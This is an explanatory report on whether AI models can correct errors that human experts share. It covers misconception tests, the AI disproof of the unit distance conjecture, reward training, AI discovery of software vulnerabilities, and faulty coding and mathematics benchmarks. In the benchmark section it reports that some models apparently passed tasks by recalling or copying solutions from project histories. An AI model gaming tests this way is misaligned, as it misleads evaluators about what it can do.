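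This is good evidence that models and people share some reasoning errors, but not that models learned these errors from people. The study compared models with a theory of human reasoning, not with people answering the same 383 problems. Its models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the correlation is moderate.

The results also don't suggest a ceiling. The average model was right on 41% of the problems, but the best was right on 92%. A logic program can mark the answers, so developers can check for this type of mistake automatically. Richardson and colleagues suggest using such problems as training examples.

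### Questions about popular misconceptions

The most direct way to look for shared misconceptions is to ask about them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

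Larger models generally did worse. When GPT-3 was asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues thought larger models were better at learning what people write, including superstitions. They recommended training models to do something other than imitate text from the web.

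The test exaggerated the problem in some ways. The researchers removed many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test especially hard for that model. They also counted answers such as "I don't know" as truthful, which favoured smaller models that said little. But larger models also did worse when choosing between given answers, so evasive replies can't explain the whole pattern. The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions.

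These results come from older language models, and TruthfulQA has since become less useful as a test. *HalluLens* (2025) calls it one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy, so newer models may well have learned its answers.

Even so, *TriEval* (2026) found that three open models got between 40% and 83% right on a sample of 30 of its questions. The models most often failed on questions about deeply embedded cultural myths. The sample is small, and at least two of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The result shows that such errors persist in small models, but it is weak evidence about the best ones.

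Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models are better than people at rejecting myths such as the claim that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite for autism. Across 28 statements, models were wrong 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%. About a fifth of the people were close to someone with autism, which the researchers suggest may have helped them.

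That explanation fits the idea of a corrective signal. People who know an autistic person can see for themselves that the myth that autistic people have no empathy is false, whereas a model mostly has to rely on what others have written. But the correct answers have been in print for years, so the models' errors don't come from a lack of human knowledge.

Models can also repeat a misconception they are able to recognise. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on health questions that rested on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but gave an answer that accepted it in 73%, so it must often have done both. If a patient asks how to do something harmful, correcting them may not protect them if the model then gives the instructions.

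### Improving without a vote

The voting experiment tests whether counting a model's answers can pick out a better one, not whether the model can improve in other ways. A vote gives the model no new information, and polling one model many times has much the same effect as lowering its temperature.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect that models could become more truthful if they could look things up, use tools or get human feedback. They also suggest training models on separate data, so their errors are less alike, or training a verifier on answers people have already checked.

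Plenty of evidence shows that models can improve where voting fails. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. Experts already knew the exam's answers, but the gain shows that a better model can correctly answer a question that most models got wrong a year earlier.

The same model can sometimes answer more accurately without outside help. Ding found that asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on both science and mathematics questions, even though it had no way to check its answers.

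A more ambitious method looks for consistency between answers to different questions, rather than agreement on a single question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had a model label statements as true or false without human labels. A program searched for labels that didn't contradict each other and that made each label easy for the model to predict from the rest. On TruthfulQA, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on the correct ones.

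This is impressive, because Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA's questions to make the popular answer wrong. The result shows that a model can contain the information needed to reject a misconception that it usually repeats. But they supported their correct answers with sources such as Wikipedia, so people had already found the truth and written it down. When experts are wrong, a model may have no such record to draw on, and its mistaken beliefs could be perfectly consistent with each other.

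## The unit distance conjecture: a checkable proof against an expert belief

A proof can expose an error that polling experts would miss because most of them share it. A mathematician can check each step without taking a view on the conclusion. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most experts had believed since 1946. The case shows a model getting past an error that experts shared, but how much its training contributed is less clear, because OpenAI has said very little about that training.

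### Pairs of points at distance one

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points are one unit from four others and each pair contains two points.

Finer grids give more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. In an example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. Each point is then one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from those three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives each point away from the edge 12 partners instead of 4. Other spacings allow more of these diagonals, but if the spacing is too fine for the number of points, many of the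 partners fall outside the grid.

With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Because log log n rises without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that any arrangement has at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed number above zero. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then found an explicit exponent of 1.014114. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is n^(4/3), so nobody yet knows the true maximum.

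To compare these rates, consider how many more points it takes before each point has ten times as many partners on average:

| Growth in the number of pairs | Points needed for ten times as many partners each |
|---|---|
| n^(4/3), the proven upper limit | 1,000 times as many |
| n^1.014, the new arrangements | about 10⁷¹ times as many |
| n^(1 + C/log log n), square grids | a multiple that itself keeps growing without limit |

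The new arrangements therefore beat the square grid only for enormous numbers of points. Understanding AI shows a small pattern built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit-distance pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

### What the experts had in common

The belief was reasonable. Nobody had substantially improved on the grids in 80 years, and mathematicians had shown that the conjecture holds for most alternative ways of measuring distance. Nine mathematicians comment separately in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), and they discuss how so many capable people missed the counterexample.

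Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in the field had spent time on the problem. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most of that effort went into proving the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little and writes that "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". Averaging makes this kind of correlated error worse, because the shared belief affected what people tried to prove as well as what they would have answered.

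According to Bloom, finding the counterexample required a good mathematician who spent a long time on the problem, seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, thought that Erdős's grid was worth generalising, and knew class field theory, a technical branch of number theory. Few people met all four conditions.

Even someone who looked for a counterexample might have given up. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to generalise it is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin points out that every such system gives Erdős's old growth rate again, so there is no hint that the choice matters. The model instead used a sequence of larger and larger number systems, which form grids in spaces of many dimensions, and projected those grids onto the plane. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly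 looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea too daunting to pursue.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the paper's nine authors would have found the counterexample with a similar amount of work, if asked to look for one. If she is right, experts could have found it but had no reason to look.

Arul Shankar reports that the model spent a large majority of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. He suggests the model had some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. This doesn't show where the tendency came from, but a model that only imitated what mathematicians had written about this problem would presumably have spent more time trying to prove the conjecture.

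Other models do seem to pick up human pessimism about open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that believing a problem is hard can hold back a model that has the skill to solve it.

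### Who checked the proof

People checked the proof first. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to look at it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of their own. Its simplest form guarantees an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

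Computers later verified versions of the argument written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that one version took 1.2 million lines. The model's own proof was 18 pages long, but it could cite a deep theorem that the Lean version had to derive from scratch. *Beyond the Library* (2026) needed only 14,831 lines because it assumed two earlier theorems without proving them, after comparing their statements with the published sources by hand.

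These checks are a good example of a corrective signal. Gowers had thought the conjecture was probably true, but his belief didn't make any step of the disproof less valid. A proof check also has very high coverage, since a valid proof settles every case of the theorem. But the formal statement can still differ from the question people meant to ask. When an agent from Google DeepMind worked on Erdős's problem 741, the result depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

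Human checking also takes time and can fail. Victor Wang notes that the process went smoothly partly because the finished argument was only a few pages long. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. People had already been too quick to believe such a claim in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

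OpenAI (2026) says the model that solved the unit distance problem is a general-purpose reasoning model, which the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing power. Outsiders therefore know that a check confirmed the answer after the model found it, but they can't tell whether checked proofs played any part in training the model. It is plausible but unproven that similar checks during training taught the model to look for such answers.

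### How a verifier can correct a model during training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the obvious candidate for how this could happen. A common form of it, which fits the outline in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say 16.
2. The verifier gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0.
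3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.
5. The cycle repeats with new questions.

Suppose a model gets the unit distance problem in training and, like most mathematicians, strongly favours the conjecture. It writes 15 attempted proofs and one correct counterexample. No valid proof of the conjecture exists, so a reliable checker gives all 15 attempts a score of 0 and the counterexample a score of 1. The average score is 1/16, or 0.0625. Subtracting it from each score leaves the counterexample with +0.9375 and each attempted proof with −0.0625, so training makes the model more likely to look for counterexamples. A majority vote over the same 16 answers would have endorsed the conjecture by 15 to 1.

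If all 16 answers are wrong, however, the average and every difference from it are 0. Training then favours none of the answers, and the model learns nothing from the question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) cites this dependence on finding a correct answer as the theoretical reason to expect a limit on such training.

How often a group contains a right answer depends on the chance p that a single try succeeds. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

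| Chance of success per try | With 16 tries | With 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

A misconception strong enough to keep a model from trying the right answer can therefore survive a perfect verifier. (Real verifiers are imperfect, and some accept wrong answers.)

Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without a k-bit hint, an expert can try all 2^k possible hints, so a ten-bit hint is worth about a thousand tries and a twenty-bit hint about a million. "Look for a counterexample" would normally take one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers thinks it was worth more here because almost everyone believed the conjecture. An expert without the hint needs more tries when the false belief is stronger.

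The right answer can't have been very rare for OpenAI's model by the time of the announcement. According to Understanding AI, a chart from the company shows that the model solved the problem in about half of its attempts with its largest thinking budget. The mathematician Xiao Ma soon found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

### Does the training add abilities?

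Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. If it only does the latter, a verifier could correct errors the model makes most of the time, but not errors it always makes.

The main test compares a model's score when it gets one try at each problem with its score when it gets many tries and any success counts. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems on its first try and 60 within 1,000 tries. If reward training raises the first number to 50 and leaves the second at 60, the model has become more reliable, but it hasn't solved anything that was previously out of reach.

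Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in their study, standard reward training often improved the first-try score but did not raise the many-tries score, and sometimes lowered it. The many-tries score can fall because the trained model gives less varied answers, so some rare correct solutions no longer turn up. This is a problem where people share a misconception, because the correct answer is then likely to be one of the rare ones.

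A more recent experiment complicates this picture. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the training does more than "sharpening", which means making a model's likelier answers likelier still, much as low-temperature sampling does. Sharpening the original model did not consistently reproduce the trained model's gain on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The researchers then let the original model write its own answers, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

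So most of the improvement came from a small number of decisions, which the original model would usually have made differently. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety than the trained model and solved more problems within 256 tries, which suggests that some of the loss of variety is avoidable. But these results don't show whether the original model could have made the same decisions itself given enough tries.

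Two other papers argue that the training can add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that controlling the order and difficulty of the training problems can enable a model to solve problems it had not solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* argues that a model can learn individual steps from problems it can already solve, then combine them into solutions it had never produced.

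This effect could be strong. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in a million tries, which is too rare to train on. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time, and the verifier can then reward those solutions directly.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model usually gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries almost anything is an "existing" ability. For practical purposes, including judging danger, a rise in success rate from one in a million to one in ten is a new ability. There is good evidence that ordinary reward training can fail to produce such rises, and a good argument that better-designed training can produce them.

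However, these experiments mostly use competition-style problems whose answers people already know. They show how models solve hard problems, but not how models overcome mistaken beliefs. A model could be capable of every step in the unit distance argument and still never attempt it because it assumes the conjecture is true. To prevent this, training would have to teach a more general habit, such as trying both to prove and to disprove a popular conjecture. Developers could plausibly teach this habit with other false conjectures, but none of these experiments tests that.

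### The cost of further training

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued separately that this kind of training will soon become too expensive to drive much progress. He accepts that reinforcement learning has taken systems past human level in other fields, but argues that it scales poorly in language models.

Ord compared two ways of using more computing power: training a model longer with rewards, and letting it think longer about each question. In OpenAI's published charts, 100 times as much thinking typically raised a score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reward training. One reason is that a model in reward training may learn only whether a long attempt was right or wrong, whereas in imitation training it gets feedback on every word.

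The early gains were nevertheless cheap, because developers had spent so little on reward training. If reward training accounts for 1% of the total training cost, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9%. Once a developer spends as much on reward training as on imitation training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it. He expected future progress to depend more on models thinking for longer, which users have to pay for each time they use a model.

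This is a serious argument, but the estimates are rough because Ord had to work from a few charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of one important pair. His trend also reflects the methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better curriculum or better use of each attempt could change it.

The unit distance result fits his account fairly well, since the model's success depended partly on how long it could think. But it also shows why the account is only partly reassuring. If a model can correct a long-standing expert error by thinking for longer, it matters less whether further reward training is affordable. The limit is then the cost of each attempt, which is low for some important problems.

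### How often models succeed

One famous success is weak evidence of how often models correct expert errors. OpenAI ran its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say in its announcement how many problems the collection contained or how many the model failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the general problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

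The same difficulty arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of its model Astra. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Where researchers have published the number of attempts, the success rates are low. Google DeepMind ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine covered only seven different problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those seven.

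Epoch AI designed a fairer test. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, which checks both by the same standard. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

The result is a useful corrective to the headlines, but it probably understates what the models can do, because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of money while translating it into Lean. One Lean version of the unit distance proof needed 1.2 million lines, so a model could have discovered the proof and still failed this test.

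Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These are not part of the official score, but they show how much persistence helps:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
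| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two problems every time and three some of the time. Epoch AI made another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems, and every one failed. Extra attempts helped with the three problems Astra sometimes solved, as one would expect if the chance of success varies enormously from problem to problem. But most of the unsolved problems got only two to five attempts each, which is too few to distinguish a 5% chance of success from no chance.

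The table also shows that counting only successes understates the cost. Each solution cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

Three of Astra's five solutions were proofs. Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Astra's three proofs count against the view that AI can only find counterexamples, though five problems are too few to show that models are equally good at both.

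Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a large OpenAI release earlier that month. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. That would be about 9 families for every 100 problems, though this isn't quite a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

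This is much better evidence than a single success because OpenAI disclosed the approximate number of problems. Most of the results also came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model, and many of the manuscripts still need independent checks.

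Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The only check on the rest is still a person with enough expertise and patience to read the proof. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

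## Software: bugs that reviewers missed for decades

Programs can expose mistakes that every reviewer has missed, much as a valid proof can. Much of the code that runs the internet is open source, so anyone can check it for mistakes. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which would be true if reviewers' errors were independent. If ten reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. But reviewers who all assume that a situation can never arise will all miss a flaw that appears only in that situation. When a flaw survives for decades in code that many capable people have read, correlated error is a likely explanation.

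### Two old flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a model made by their employer, Anthropic, found several such flaws. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and that many firewalls use. For 27 years, an attacker could have used the flaw to crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet.

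The flaw combined two mistakes. The first mattered only if two conditions held at once. Because those conditions seemed to contradict each other, a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that the code was safe. The second mistake, normally harmless, allowed both conditions to hold.

Another flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many video services rely on. It appeared only when FFmpeg processed a video with a structure that no normal video would have. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and check for crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to make much use of the flaw, so they didn't consider it critical.

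In both programs, the code worked for the data that people normally send. Reviewers may have missed the flaws because they shared an assumption about that data, but this is less clear, since nobody knows how many people had read the relevant lines closely. Discussing a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, Carlini and colleagues mention that people also skip a file because they think "obviously someone would have checked that before". If everyone thinks this, nobody checks the file, so this error is also correlated, but overcoming it takes patience more than insight.

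A model can search the same code many times inexpensively. The researchers ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

### Why a crash is such a good signal

The researchers used a simple procedure:

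1. The model ranks each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate copies of the model each get one file, starting with the highest-ranked, and a short request to find a vulnerability.
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, the copy can revise it and try again.
4. The copy either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw, with a demonstration that triggers it.
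5. Another copy checks whether the flaw is real and important.

The most important part is running the program. Suppose a program has room for ten names and tries to store an eleventh. A memory checker, a tool that watches how a running program uses memory, reports the violation even if every reviewer was sure there could never be eleven names. It also exposes the model's own mistakes, since a convincing description of a flaw isn't enough to trigger a report. The researchers sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

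Mozilla has had a similar experience with its own system for Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that early attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla credits the improvement to more capable models and to a system that lets them create and run test cases. In a single release, it fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, including some that fuzzers had missed for years. In April 2026, it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

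This is the best evidence in the case, because Mozilla's engineers had to understand and repair each bug. It also shows that the crash signal was not enough by itself. Fuzzers had tested the same code for crashes for years without producing the inputs that would trigger these. The model contributed guesses about which unusual inputs were worth trying.

Testing for crashes also covers less than checking a proof, because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. The findings therefore show that a model can find flaws that people missed, but not how many flaws both people and the model miss.

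### How many of the findings are real?

Mythos Preview later produced far more reports than people could check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, as of 22 May 2026, the model had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%.

That is a high success rate, but the reviewed reports were probably not a random sample. Echo, a software security company that compiled the figures, warns that 90.8% may describe only the best candidates. If every unreviewed report were false, 7.5% of the total would be real, and if every one were true, 99% would be. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't tell from the review where the actual figure falls between them.

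Later figures are harder to interpret. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record of its reports nearly five months after the project began. The record listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings it had checked were real. Comparing fixes with withdrawals is somewhat unfair, because a maintainer (someone who looks after a program) can probably dismiss a false report faster than fix a real flaw. The withdrawals were only about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the record, but 2,096 findings had reached maintainers without a confirmed fix, so many more withdrawals could follow.

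Garrity also mentions a small but discouraging example from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer received five reports from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

#### Severity

The model was much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. Carlini and colleagues initially reported that human contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a larger review of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but judged only 62.4% to be high or critical.

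The software's maintainers were even stricter. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security reports that only one of eight findings rated "critical" kept that rating after independent scoring and maintainers' review. Maintainers rated one of the others low because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

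This pattern makes sense because running a program can show that it misuses memory, but not how people install it, who can access it, or what other protections surround it. Maintainers often know these things. If the contractors judged from much the same information as the model, their close agreement with it may have been partly a shared error, though the first sample may also have been unusually clear-cut.

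#### Who deserves the credit?

Other critics doubt that Mythos Preview did as much as Anthropic's announcements suggested. VulnCheck, a security company, found 75 entries mentioning Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Forty of these credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly credited Project Glasswing, the programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to the model. However, the catalogue lags behind discoveries, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it.

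In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" without an overall false-alarm rate. They add that the security company Aisle replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. In June 2026, the site's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* went further and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

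Mozilla reports that upgrading the model makes its whole system more effective, which suggests that the newer model was an improvement. But Mozilla was also improving the system itself, so we can't tell from the number of bugs found how much of the gain came from the model. Aisle's result is also hard to weigh, because finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced that it exists.

None of this supports the cap argument much. If cheap public models can also find flaws that people overlooked for decades, this kind of human error is easier to overcome than Anthropic's account implies.

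### Mistakes that cause no crash

Many serious flaws never make a program misuse memory. Carlini and colleagues call one group of these logic bugs, in which the code does something that its specification or security rules forbid. For example, a login page can run smoothly while admitting people without a password. The researchers acknowledge that their nearly perfect way of confirming findings doesn't work for logic bugs, because the program never does anything that a tool can easily recognise as forbidden.

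They report that the model still found many such bugs, including ways to log in without a password. It could find them because it understood what a login page is for. Sometimes there is also a good test, since anyone can try to log in without a password. In wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, Mythos Preview demonstrated a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A forged certificate that the software accepts is nearly as convincing evidence of a bug as a crash, but someone has to know that the software should have rejected it.

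The signal gets weaker as the mistake moves from the code to the ideas behind it:

| Mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The program misuses memory | a memory checker, once someone finds the right input |
| The code breaks a known rule | a test of that rule, if someone writes one |
| The design is unsafe even when the code works | an attack, or a person who questions the design |
| People misunderstood what the software should do | its effects on users, perhaps much later |

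Software can pass every test and still be unsafe because its design is wrong. A bank might let customers reset a password by giving their mother's maiden name, which other people can find out. Or a hospital might order software that warns doctors when a patient takes two particular drugs on the same day, when in fact the drugs are dangerous if taken within a week of each other. A program that follows the order exactly will miss most of the danger. If the hospital's staff, the programmers and the writers of medical websites all make the same mistake about the drugs, a model that reads what they wrote will find little evidence that the order is wrong, and running the program won't reveal the mistake.

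### Human errors inside tests

Most programming tasks don't have anything as objective as a memory checker. Developers use tests instead. People usually write those tests, so their mistakes can end up in the reward.

Suppose a programmer believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, so she writes a test that requires a calendar program to include 29 February 1900. But 1900 was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. If a model writes 16 programs and only one makes the programmer's mistake, that program passes the test and the 15 correct ones fail, so training on the results makes the mistake more likely.

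#### Two collections of programming problems

Researchers have found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a real bug that people reported and fixed in an open-source project. A model gets the report and the old code, then writes a fix that has to pass hidden tests. Three expert engineers had independently reviewed each problem to check that it was fair.

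In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the tests:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, and would reject good solutions over details that didn't matter. One required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned.
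- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and checked for things that the problem didn't ask for. In one case the original programmers had fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three, but the problem described only one.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its model had found difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full collection of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could easily have been mistaken for models reaching the limit of their ability.

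Scores can also be too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, apparently partly from memory. In one case, the tests required a detail that the problem didn't explain, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that detail from the project's later release notes. So a faulty test can reward a model for remembering what a particular programmer did.

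OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another collection, SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the advice after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated process with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of tasks.

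The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 19.7% of tasks, so even if only 27.4% of tasks are broken, the lower estimate, it must pass broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the collection. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes, some may be lucky guesses about hidden requirements, and some may be copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the collection because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

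OpenAI blames the way people build these collections. Programmers write a test to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't intend it as a fair standard for every solution. Both audits examined tests that measure models, and the tests that companies use for training may be better or worse. But a developer who trained a model on tests like these would reward some of the same mistakes.

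#### Wrong answers in mathematics

Expert review also missed errors in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem when *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the collection, but a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12.

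The gap between 5% and 42% is alarming, but the two figures may not be fully comparable, because the collection changed after 2024 and the later review may have counted smaller errors. Reviewers may also have missed errors because checking a problem properly could take days, rather than because they shared a false belief about mathematics. Whatever the reason, the fact that an author and a reviewer agreed on an answer was poor evidence that it was right.

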